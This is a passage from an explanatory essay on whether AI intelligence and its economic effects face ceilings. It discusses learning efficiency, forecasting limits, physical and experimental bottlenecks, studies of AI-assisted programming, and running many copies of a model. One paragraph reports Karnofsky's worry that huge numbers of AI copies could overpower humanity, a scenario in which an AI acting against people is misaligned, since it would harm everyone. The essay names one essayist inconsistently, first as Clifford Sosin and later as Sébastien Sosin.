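If all four are true, a machine could be only slightly more intelligent than a capable person, and people could share most of its other advantages.

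The third premise has the least support. In 2019, Chollet himself saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. Nobody can use his formula to calculate how close people are to the highest possible efficiency, because it requires the shortest program that does a task, and no general method exists for finding that program.

The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026), disputes Chollet's conclusion but accepts this premise. As evidence, he cites ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Towell reports that people score about 85% and AI systems much less. The claim about AI is out of date for the original puzzles, since OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on them in December 2024, using a very large amount of computation. However, a high score doesn't imply a high ratio, because an AI model's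 training data count as priors or experience. The model has had vastly more of these than any person, so it could solve more puzzles and still be the less efficient learner.

### What an efficient learner can still lack

Even if people learned as efficiently as possible, a learner with more to learn from could still do better. Suppose two researchers want to estimate the share of patients a drug helps, and the true share is half. The typical error of a good estimate from *n* patients is √(0.25 / *n*). The first researcher has data on 100 patients and uses it perfectly, so her typical error is 5 percentage points. The second has the records of 10,000 patients and carelessly loses half of them. Her typical error is still only 0.7 points, about a seventh of the first researcher's, even though she used her data less efficiently.

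Even if a machine learned no more efficiently than a person, it could outdo every person in the same way, provided that the extra data existed. Greater speed would let it work through more data, and a larger memory would let it retain more of what it learned.

Better starting assumptions can also help when the data stay the same. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes a hypothetical language model trained to predict records of astronomical observations. The model might find cycles that no astronomer had noticed, and so predict new observations better than anyone. Chollet's formula counts useful assumptions as priors, which increase the denominator, so the model might get a low intelligence score despite making the best predictions in the world.

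Towell mainly objects to the fourth premise, that tools can make up for a small memory. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can think about only seven or so at once, and so will miss a pattern that depends on hundreds of them together. His example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule influence one another's positions. Biologists using supercomputers tried for decades to predict the final shape before Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold succeeded.

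Towell also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. He infers that because human learning is so good at the problems our ancestors faced, it must be poor at others. The theorem is too weak for his purpose, because those other problems might all be patternless ones that nobody will ever want to solve.

Chollet's 2019 paper has better evidence that human ability is specialised. People can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a flat map. When asked to find the *longest* route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three, and practically unable to do it in four. So people may be close to the best possible learners for problems that resemble finding their way around, but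 far from it for other problems whose answers are also useful.

Chollet anticipates part of this in his posts. He expects machines to have many advantages over people besides intelligence, and he could count AlphaFold among the tools that give people the same advantages, since people built it and biologists use it. Smith doubts that tools and teamwork are enough, because colleagues can share only the patterns they can explain to one another. Some regularities in nature may be too diffuse for anyone to explain, but a computer could still use them. If Smith is right, people could be close to the maximum of Chollet's ratio and still fall far short of the best possible performance on the tasks themselves.

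### Everyday judgement

Smith's own conjecture covers fewer abilities. He suggests that people are highly specialised in finding patterns in a little data, combining them into intuition and judgement, and putting the result into words, and that they may be close to the theoretical maximum in these areas. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who can seem superhuman when discussing mathematics but would sound like any fairly clever person when discussing where to have lunch or which film to see. AI might likewise surpass Tao at mathematics without ever choosing restaurants much better than a thoughtful person.

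Every judgement depends on data, and nobody can extract more information than the data contain. If people already extract nearly all the information that bears on where to have lunch, no machine can choose much better. Smith thinks this could explain why AI has improved quickly at mathematics, coding and forecasting while ordinary conversation with a chatbot does not seem much more intelligent than before. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he groups forecasting with mathematics.

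How clever a chatbot seems is poor evidence about a ceiling on AI's intelligence, because small talk gives a brilliant speaker few chances to do better than a competent one. For the same reason, games against Ann could hardly show whether Ben or Cleo was the better player.

The ceiling also depends on whose information we count. A friend who recommends a film knows the viewer's tastes from some conversations, while a streaming service has records of what millions of people watched and where they stopped. The friend may make the best recommendation possible from what they know and still fall well short of what someone could do with both sources. Smith's conjecture is more convincing when nobody has the missing information, such as whether the cook will have a bad night. It also fits the evolutionary argument, since people have been judging one another for far longer than they have been doing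 algebra. But he offers it only as a possibility, and there is no agreed way to score a choice of lunch.

### Two predictions about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games mislead people about other tasks. They attribute the superiority of chess programs to speed, and argue that most real tasks don't require long calculations at high speed. When a task does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. They therefore expect AI to "blow past human performance" in relatively few real tasks. In many others, they think high irreducible error limits how well anyone can perform, and people are already "essentially near that limit".

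This conclusion requires both that much of the outcome is random and that trained people already use nearly all the information that remains. A biased coin shows why randomness alone is not enough. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who has noticed the bias can do no better than call heads on every throw and be right 70% of the time. Someone who calls heads and tails equally often is right half the time and could improve by 20 percentage points, although the coin is just as random. Nobody knows the figure that corresponds to 70% for an election, so nobody can directly determine the best possible accuracy.

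Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They say this applies particularly to teams, and especially to teams with "simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

The first prediction compares AI with trained people, so an AI system could forecast better than most of the public, or even most experts, without contradicting it. The condition in the second prediction also rules out much of the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested how well language models could persuade people. Some participants only had to say at the end whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity of their own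 accord. Success at changing opinions or raising donations would therefore not refute the prediction. Persuading someone to hand their savings to a fraudster would be closer to what it covers.

The prediction puts no number on "meaningfully", and Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as impatience and poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone in the tenth hour of a conversation that any human persuader would have left after the first. If we make an allowance for impatience, the prediction would still hold, but the person would still have given in, so for practical purposes patience is part of the ability to persuade.

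### Whether the present best is near the limit

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It points out that there is no single human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. People often mistake a champion's performance for the limit of human potential until someone with more skill or better tools surpasses it. The project compares this to mistaking the fastest runner's speed, 25 miles an hour, for the physical limit, the speed of light.

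It tells the history of forecasting in the same way. A writer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. The political scientist Philip Tetlock, who began studying forecasters around 1985, identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of weighting many people's forecasts so that the combined forecast could beat individual ones. At each stage, someone could have mistaken the best performance so far for the best possible.

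The history shows that earlier champions were below the ceiling, but not how far below, because people keep breaking records even when performance is very close to the ceiling. Suppose people's skill in one task is spread evenly between 0 and a ceiling of 1. In another task, skill averages 1 and has no ceiling, but higher levels are exponentially rarer. The table shows the average score of the best person in groups of different sizes.

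| People in the group | Best score with a ceiling of 1 | Best score with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 14.4 |

A larger group tends to produce a better champion in both tasks, so every champion eventually loses the title. But the new champion does noticeably better only in the task without a ceiling, so to learn from a series of records, one has to look at how much each improved on the last. The AI Futures Project thinks human talent has a long tail, as in the last column, but in any task scored as a percentage, the tail must end at the maximum score.

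Holding or losing the title is therefore weak evidence of how close a champion was to the ceiling, as the cases of Tinsley and Lee showed. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example in forecasting, which it thinks probably has some room for improvement, but perhaps not very much.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They were puzzled to see rising human performance used as an objection, because they regard it as central to their thesis. They explain that irreducible error can change over time. For example, better polling and better training both make better forecasts possible, and some of the improvement in training may come from research done with AI. They also reject the evolutionary argument, because they think human abilities come more from tools and knowledge than from biology.

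They think the calculations behind a forecast are fairly simple, so that a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information from the evidence. In their view, this makes forecasting unlike chess, where a machine can gain a decisive lead through an enormous amount of computation.

This answer weakens the argument from history. If the ceiling rises whenever polling improves, the long rise in accuracy does not show how far below the ceiling people were at any one time. A fair test would give a team and an AI system the same evidence on the same day and compare their forecasts.

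The argument therefore depends most on the claim that the calculations are simple, which is open to doubt. Averaging the polls is simple, but the evidence about an election also includes thousands of speeches, local news reports and economic figures, more than a team could read before the vote. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting if most of that material adds nothing to the polls. If it adds a lot, reading speed is an advantage, and forecasting is more like chess than they think.

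### Comparing AI with a person who has AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with people who work without it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that human intelligence is special because it can use tools and absorb other intelligences. If AI is one more such tool, its abilities count as part of its users' abilities, so AI cannot be much more capable than people who use it.

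Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to speak of power instead of intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains why the two should be kept separate. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, he argues, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. This distinction supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one way, since a highly intelligent system need not be powerful. But it also means that the growth of human power through tools cannot show whether human thinking is close to the best possible.

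The satire about supersized machines mocked comparisons of this kind. The serious objection is that they count the machine's gains as human performance. Imagine a radiologist who finds 80% of tumours when working alone and a program that finds 95%. If the radiologist accepts the program's findings, the two together also find 95%. The pair would still tie with the program if it found 85% or 100%. Comparing the program with the radiologist working alone shows that the radiologist had room to improve by at least 15 percentage points.

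Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people should be judged with their tools, as astronomers are judged with their telescopes. That is reasonable for some purposes. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program wants to know how well its radiologists will do with it, and anyone asking whether people can keep control of AI should also count the AI systems helping them. But astronomers still decide where to point the telescope and what the picture means. When the program does the whole job and the person only passes on the answer, the result doesn't measure human ability.

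Measuring headroom therefore requires that the humans not use the AI system being tested. The original forecasting prediction meets this requirement fairly well, because it allows the team only simple automated tools. If those tools included the best AI available, the team could tie with it by copying its forecasts, and the prediction would hold however good AI became.

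## The case that data, experiments and physical inputs run out first

Even on a task where people perform far below what is possible, a more able system might do little better, because most work takes more than intelligence. A surgeon needs an operating theatre, and a chemist has to wait for the result of an experiment. On this view, AI's ability could keep rising while its results level off, because data, experiments or physical inputs have run short.

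Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and listed five things that would still slow them down.

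Experiments can only go as fast as the things they study. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people take years. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence with the same measurements might do little better. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Human laws, habits and fears add further limits, and Amodei thinks they have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.

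Amodei still expects AI to have very large effects. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first, and AI to then find ways around most of them. It might, for example, help build the bigger particle accelerator that the physicists need.

### A model in which intelligence saturates

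The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu turned this reasoning into a model of the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide work into two sectors. The intelligence sector contains everything that can be done remotely, such as writing a report, and they assume that AI could eventually do all of it. The physical sector contains everything that requires equipment or a person on site, including surgery and classroom teaching, however much thought they take. They put about 30% of workers in the physical sector, roughly the share of American workers whose jobs require them to use their feet or legs.

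At best, intelligence can make full use of the available bodies and machines. Kording's blog post *Intelligence saturation* gives the example of a baseball player, who would still miss some balls even with an infinitely capable brain because there is a limit to how fast human arms can move.

The model combines the two sectors with a formula that economists often use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

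`Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)`

Y is output, P is the physical input and I is the intelligence input. The weight τ sets how much the physical input counts, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements, like pilots and planes, when the elasticity is below 1, and substitutes, like gas and electric heating, when it is above 1.

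Take a bakery in which I is the quality of the recipes and planning, and P is the ovens and the people who work them. If both inputs have equal weight and ρ is −1, the formula becomes

`Y = (0.5/I + 0.5/P)^(−1)`

When I and P are both 1, output is 1. Doubling I gives (0.25 + 0.5)^(−1), or 1.33. As I grows towards infinity, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Perfect recipes and planning would only double the number of loaves. To bake more than that, the owner would have to buy ovens and hire staff.

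As intelligence increases, its marginal return falls much faster than output rises. With P at 1, the marginal return is 2/(1 + I)², which drops from 0.5 when I is 1 to 0.0002 when I is 100. Over the same range, the marginal return to physical input rises from 0.5 to nearly 2. An additional oven becomes almost four times as valuable, which gives the owner a strong reason to buy more.

The results change greatly if the inputs can easily replace each other. The table varies only the elasticity, keeping P at 1 and the weights equal. Kording and Marinescu use all three values of ρ in their simulations.

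| Intelligence input | Output, elasticity 0.5 (ρ = −1) | Output, elasticity 0.9 (ρ = −0.1) | Output, elasticity 1.33 (ρ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.96 | 3.72 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.69 | 18.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 109 | 71,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 1,024 | No limit |

In the last column, intelligence can substitute for physical inputs, so output has no ceiling. Online lessons that fully replaced classroom teaching would be an example of this substitution. In the middle column, the inputs are still complements and output has a ceiling, but that ceiling is 1,024 times the starting level. Few people would describe an economy that had grown even a hundredfold as saturated.

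The model does not determine how high the ceiling is. Nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence replaces physical inputs across the economy. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 as their main value, borrowed from estimates of how easily machinery replaces labour in American manufacturing. They also give the physical input an illustrative weight of 0.2. With those two values and both inputs starting at 1, unlimited intelligence would multiply output by about 11.

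The model also measures AI by effective compute, so it does not separate the effect of a smarter system from that of more copies of the same system. The bakery might get very different results from one brilliant planner than from a thousand ordinary ones.

### What the model implies for wages

In this model, automation affects wages in two opposing ways. When AI does more of the intelligence tasks, output rises, and physical workers become more valuable because they have better plans and designs. But people who lose office work move into physical jobs, where more workers share the same equipment, which lowers wages.

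In the main simulation, wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over a growing share of the intelligence tasks while the amounts of AI and equipment stay fixed. If the amount of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and level off. If it doubles every two years and the two sectors are substitutes, wages fall before automation is complete, and then grow slowly without limit.

Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate the rise and fall in wages, so that pattern is not a forecast. With a larger weight on the physical sector, wages rise throughout. Another result is easier to check against the real economy. Under the model's assumptions, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises, so a stable share would be reassuring.

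Kording and Marinescu argue that intelligence already has diminishing returns. They cite a long-running study of children with very high IQ scores, most of whom had reasonable but unspectacular careers. The study had turned away two children who later won Nobel Prizes. They also note that computing power doubled about every two years for decades, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. And the world employs more and more researchers, but each contributes less to growth than before.

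This evidence is suggestive at best. The gifted children were much closer in ability to their classmates than a superintelligence would be to any person, and older computers could do only a small part of intellectual work. Research may have become less productive because the easy discoveries are gone. If so, greater ability might matter more for the harder problems that remain.

### Whether reasoning can produce new facts

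The investor Clifford Sosin applies a similar argument to knowledge in his essay *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*. Noah Smith quotes him at length on his blog, Noahpinion. Sosin thinks people know only sparse, scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps. A better reasoner fills them faster, he says, "but it doesn't produce new facts".

In *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, Sébastien Sosin divides subjects into two kinds. In law, coding and mathematics, the rules are consistent and the relevant facts are known, so reasoning can solve the problem. In biology, materials and economics, someone has to run the trial or build the prototype, so he expects discovery to go at the speed of experiments. He still thinks AI's effect could match that of the Industrial Revolution.

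How much someone can infer from a set of facts depends on what else they know. Suppose a metallurgist has measured the strength of an alloy at 10% and 20% nickel. If strength changes smoothly, she can estimate it at 15% without making a sample. If a different crystal structure forms at 14%, her estimate could be badly wrong. She could not predict that change from the two measurements alone, however hard she thought about them, but a good enough theory of how metal atoms arrange themselves might let her.

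AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and it could not have done so without those measurements. Once trained, it could predict the shapes of a great many proteins that nobody had measured, so reasoning replaced many of the experiments that would otherwise have followed.

Amodei argues that scientists often have the facts long before they have the idea. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists adapted into a gene-editing tool. He says they had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. The history only partly supports him. Researchers noticed CRISPR's odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but no experiment confirmed that they helped bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. A cleverer biologist might have suggested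 the right experiments much sooner, but someone would still have had to do them.

### What happened when programmers used AI

Programming requires little equipment beyond a computer, so AI should meet few physical limits there. But one large study found that much of the gain from AI disappeared between writing code and releasing finished software, and another found that AI produced more code than people could review.

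Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption were probably using it privately. Developers chose whether to adopt, so this was not a randomised experiment. But adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand, and the researchers also applied the method to coding tools without AI to check for false effects.

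With the full range of tools, including agents that complete tasks on their own, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, or saved bundles of changes, rose by 180%. Pull requests, in which a developer asks colleagues to check changes and add them to the program, rose by about 150%. Developers worked on 50% more projects, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by only 30%.

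Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of stages that each need human effort. AI writes the code, but people still review it and decide when to release it. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This makes the two much stronger complements than anything in the table above. In the bakery formula with equal weights, that value would limit the gain from unlimited AI with unchanged human effort to 26%.

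Releases are an imperfect measure of final output, because a release that fixes one fault counts as much as one that adds ten features. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four online software marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, users may take time to find them, or people may have only so many hours a day for apps, however good the apps are.

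Earlier tools had smaller effects. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. But Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the resulting productivity gain at only 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers.

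The other study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), shows what an organisation can do about a bottleneck. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed each month by using AI. The study covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Most of the increase came long after the announcement.

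Some of that increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use, however. The company set no limit on spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its bill per developer for the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

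The extra code then needed review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company got past the bottleneck by handing much of the reviewing to AI. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but He and colleagues did not directly measure hidden faults or how useful the new code was. In both studies, the scarce input was human attention. A better AI system may be able to replace that, but it is harder to replace a telescope or a patient in a clinical trial.

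### How long each step takes

Many biologists doubt that AI will transform their field, because better analysis cannot improve bad data. Amodei replies that a sufficiently able system would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments, inventing better instruments, and directing people or robots in the laboratory. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers.

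He argues that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many of the projects were small and cheap. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. These are informed guesses from someone who has worked in biology and now runs a company that sells AI. Besides skill, repeated success can also reflect the money and colleagues that a first success attracts.

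One way to test the reply is to count the time. If a project needs N rounds of experiments, one after another, and each takes t weeks of thought and d weeks of waiting, the total is

`T = N × (t + d)`

Faster thinking shortens only t. Better experiments reduce N, and better instruments reduce d. A laboratory searching for a drug might run 20 rounds, each with two weeks of thought and four weeks of waiting for cells to grow, and then a three-year trial in patients. Each row of the table adds an improvement to those above it.

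| Improvement | Laboratory work | Laboratory work and trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 weeks | 276 weeks |
| Thinking takes no time | 80 weeks | 236 weeks |
| Better experiments halve the number of rounds | 40 weeks | 196 weeks |
| A new instrument gives results in one week | 10 weeks | 166 weeks |

Instant thought makes the laboratory work only 1.5 times as fast, but all three improvements together make it 12 times as fast. This supports Amodei's view that ability helps most when it changes the experiments. With the trial included, however, the three improvements make the whole project only 1.7 times as fast, because none of them shortens the trial.

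Better design can save many experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, nobody has any idea which, and mixing compounds does not affect how they work. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A chemist who tests a mixture of half the compounds, then half of those that remain, and so on, needs only ten. No one can guarantee an answer in fewer, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities.

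She can even run the ten tests at the same time. She numbers the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares one mixture for each digit, containing every compound that has a 1 in that place. The mixtures that work show which digits of the right compound's number are 1. She now needs ten tests instead of hundreds and waits once instead of ten times, but she still has to wait for the bacteria to grow.

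The same applies to the trial. To learn whether a drug helps patients survive for three years, doctors have to wait three years, unless an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, reliably predicts survival. AI might find such a sign in old medical records. If it can't, showing that a sign is reliable would also require following patients for years.

AI may overcome these limits much sooner where experiments are quick and cheap. Smith's example is refining rare earths, metals that are very hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning many small tricks that nobody has fully written down. Smith suggests that a rival could fill its plant with sensors, let AI propose small changes, keep those that work, and catch up much faster. Each experiment would produce the new facts that Sosin says reasoning cannot supply.

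Physical equipment takes longer to expand. Kording and Marinescu report that the American economy's capital input, which includes machines and buildings, grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years. They say the price of using AI for a given task halves roughly every six months. Because of this difference, they treat physical inputs as almost fixed.

A reader of Kording's post objected that robots may be limited mainly by their lack of intelligence. If so, better AI would soon provide more physical labour too. In the bakery formula, doubling both inputs doubles output, and the ceiling on output is always twice P. If robots helped to build more robots and factories, so that P doubled every year, the ceiling would rise about a thousandfold in a decade.

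No one knows whether physical production could grow that fast. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion of the economics of AI said there is a limit to how much an assembly line can improve in five minutes, however many engineers work on it. New factories also need metals, electricity and land. The software company could hand its reviews to AI within months because it needed no outside permission, but a power line or a new rule for drug trials may need the consent of landowners, regulators or voters.

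## The case that human-level ability in large numbers is enough

The owner of a trained AI model can start another copy in minutes if a computer is free to run it, while a company that needs another good engineer has to find one, and a country that wants more of them has to wait for them to grow up. Some writers therefore think the maximum intelligence AI could reach hardly matters, as long as enough copies of a system no cleverer than a skilled person can work fast and without rest.

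Holden Karnofsky put a number on the idea in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined a model that could do whatever a person can do when working remotely, and nothing more. Training such a model takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it could afterwards run a great many copies. He adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

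```
training the model:   10^30 operations
running one copy:     10^14 operations per second
total running time:   10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds
                      = about 300 million years
```

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. They would outnumber the American armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and amount to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. If each needed a thousand times as many operations per second, perhaps because it worked through every problem at length, the same computers could run only 300,000. Karnofsky expected the number to grow in any case, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation. He worried that so many copies could overpower humanity.

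On Noahpinion, Noah Smith describes three ways AI could greatly raise productivity without being much cleverer than one person, the first of which is copying. The supply of human workers depends on the birth rate, which nobody knows how to raise by much. A firm can get more AI workers by reinvesting some of its income in data centres, which Smith compares to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. However, supply may not keep up with demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for text processing by AI models was growing much faster than the computing capacity to meet it.

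### How much work 30,000 agents do

Anthropic already runs copies on a large scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, and a full-time employee works about 40:

`30,000 × 168 / 40 = 126,000`

The agents would therefore match 126,000 full-time employees if an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's. It could be worth more, because an agent writes much faster than a person. But some agents only check what others have done, and some of the work may have little value. In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code that hardly anyone needs.

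Agents also need people to direct them. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely alone.

If people must still do a share *h* of the labour in every project, even unlimited free AI agents can multiply what a given staff produces by at most 1/*h*. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. That would require the human share to fall to 1% or 0.1%. The Decoder also reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

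Extra copies help least when each step depends on the one before. Ten mathematicians can prove ten separate results in about the time one needs to prove one, but not if each proof uses the previous result. A mathematician who thought ten times as fast would save time in both cases.

Even working faster brings a less than proportional gain when people have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) that making researchers work about five times as fast would only double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would require a much larger speedup, which Redwood interprets as about forty times.

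### What extra ability saves

In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written for his blog Second Thoughts when GPT-4 was new, Steve Newman explains the advantage that large numbers of less capable workers would have to make up for. A more capable worker finds a plan with fewer steps and makes fewer failed attempts at each step, and these savings multiply. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long to finish the project.

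Newman illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour. A fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does it fly? One can add up the infinite series of trips, which are 12 miles, 2.4 miles, 0.48 miles and so on, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

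A thousand people who all add up the trips will finish no sooner than one would. But if one of them notices the shortcut, the others can see at once that it works and use it too. Newman thinks copying would also remove a common delay in projects, when a whole team waits for the one member who understands some part of the work. An AI team could copy that member, memories included.

He expects a million Einsteins to achieve more than one Einstein would, but with diminishing returns, because they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

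### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

When *p* is 0.001, ten attempts give a 1% chance of success, a thousand give 63%, and five thousand give more than 99%. Repetition can turn a system that nearly always fails into a reliable one. But if *p* is zero, more attempts don't help. Newman reports a common view among physicists that someone else would eventually have found special relativity, because experiments were pointing towards it, but that general relativity might have come much later without Einstein. If so, the other physicists had almost no chance of finding general relativity in those years, even though there were many of them.

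Copies of one model are also far from independent, because they tend to fail on the same problems. If a model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving one problem in ten, and no chance of solving the other nine, its average success rate is still 0.001. But after a thousand attempts at each problem, it will solve about 10% of them instead of 63%.

Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and *p* is 0.001, a thousand attempts produce, on average, one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass the check. Ten thousand attempts produce ten right and a hundred wrong, so picking a right one is as hard as before. Adding a second checker with the same error rates, but whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would help far more than adding attempts, because it would leave only one wrong answer for every ten right ones.

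On a long job, when the work is checked also matters. The table gives the average number of steps a worker must carry out to complete a ten-step job in which every step must be right. In the last column, the worker learns only at the end whether the job succeeded, and starts again if it failed.

| Chance of getting a step right | Checking every step | Checking only the finished job |
|---|---|---|
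| 90% | 11 | 29 |
| 50% | 20 | 10,240 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 billion |

If every step is checked, a worker who is right half the time has to do less than twice as much work as one who is right 90% of the time, so a second copy makes up the difference. If the work is checked only at the end, the less accurate worker has to do more than 350 times as much, and making up the difference takes hundreds of copies.

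### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months.

By Elo's formula, a player rated 1,000 points below Kasparov would score about 0.3% against him on average. The crowd did far better than that. Its tenth move had not been played in any recorded game, and it gave him serious trouble. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

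Organisation made much of the difference. Internet voters had lost easily to another champion, Anatoly Karpov, in 1996, so the hosts recruited four young experts to recommend moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a running record of everyone's analysis so that people didn't have to repeat one another's work. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

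By then, only seven pieces remained. Computers have since worked out every continuation of that position and shown that it was a draw. On the 54th move, three of the four experts recommended one of two moves that would have kept the draw. The fourth, Krush, recommended a move that lost. The voters could not tell which moves were right and chose Krush's.

The game is an imperfect test of whether numbers can make up for lower ability. Russian grandmasters and chess programs helped the crowd, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two advisers. Most of the voters were also much less skilled than the workers Karnofsky imagines copying. Still, the well-organised crowd came within a few moves of drawing with the best player in the world, though at the end it lacked a reliable way to choose between its ideas.

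### Moving Bun to another language

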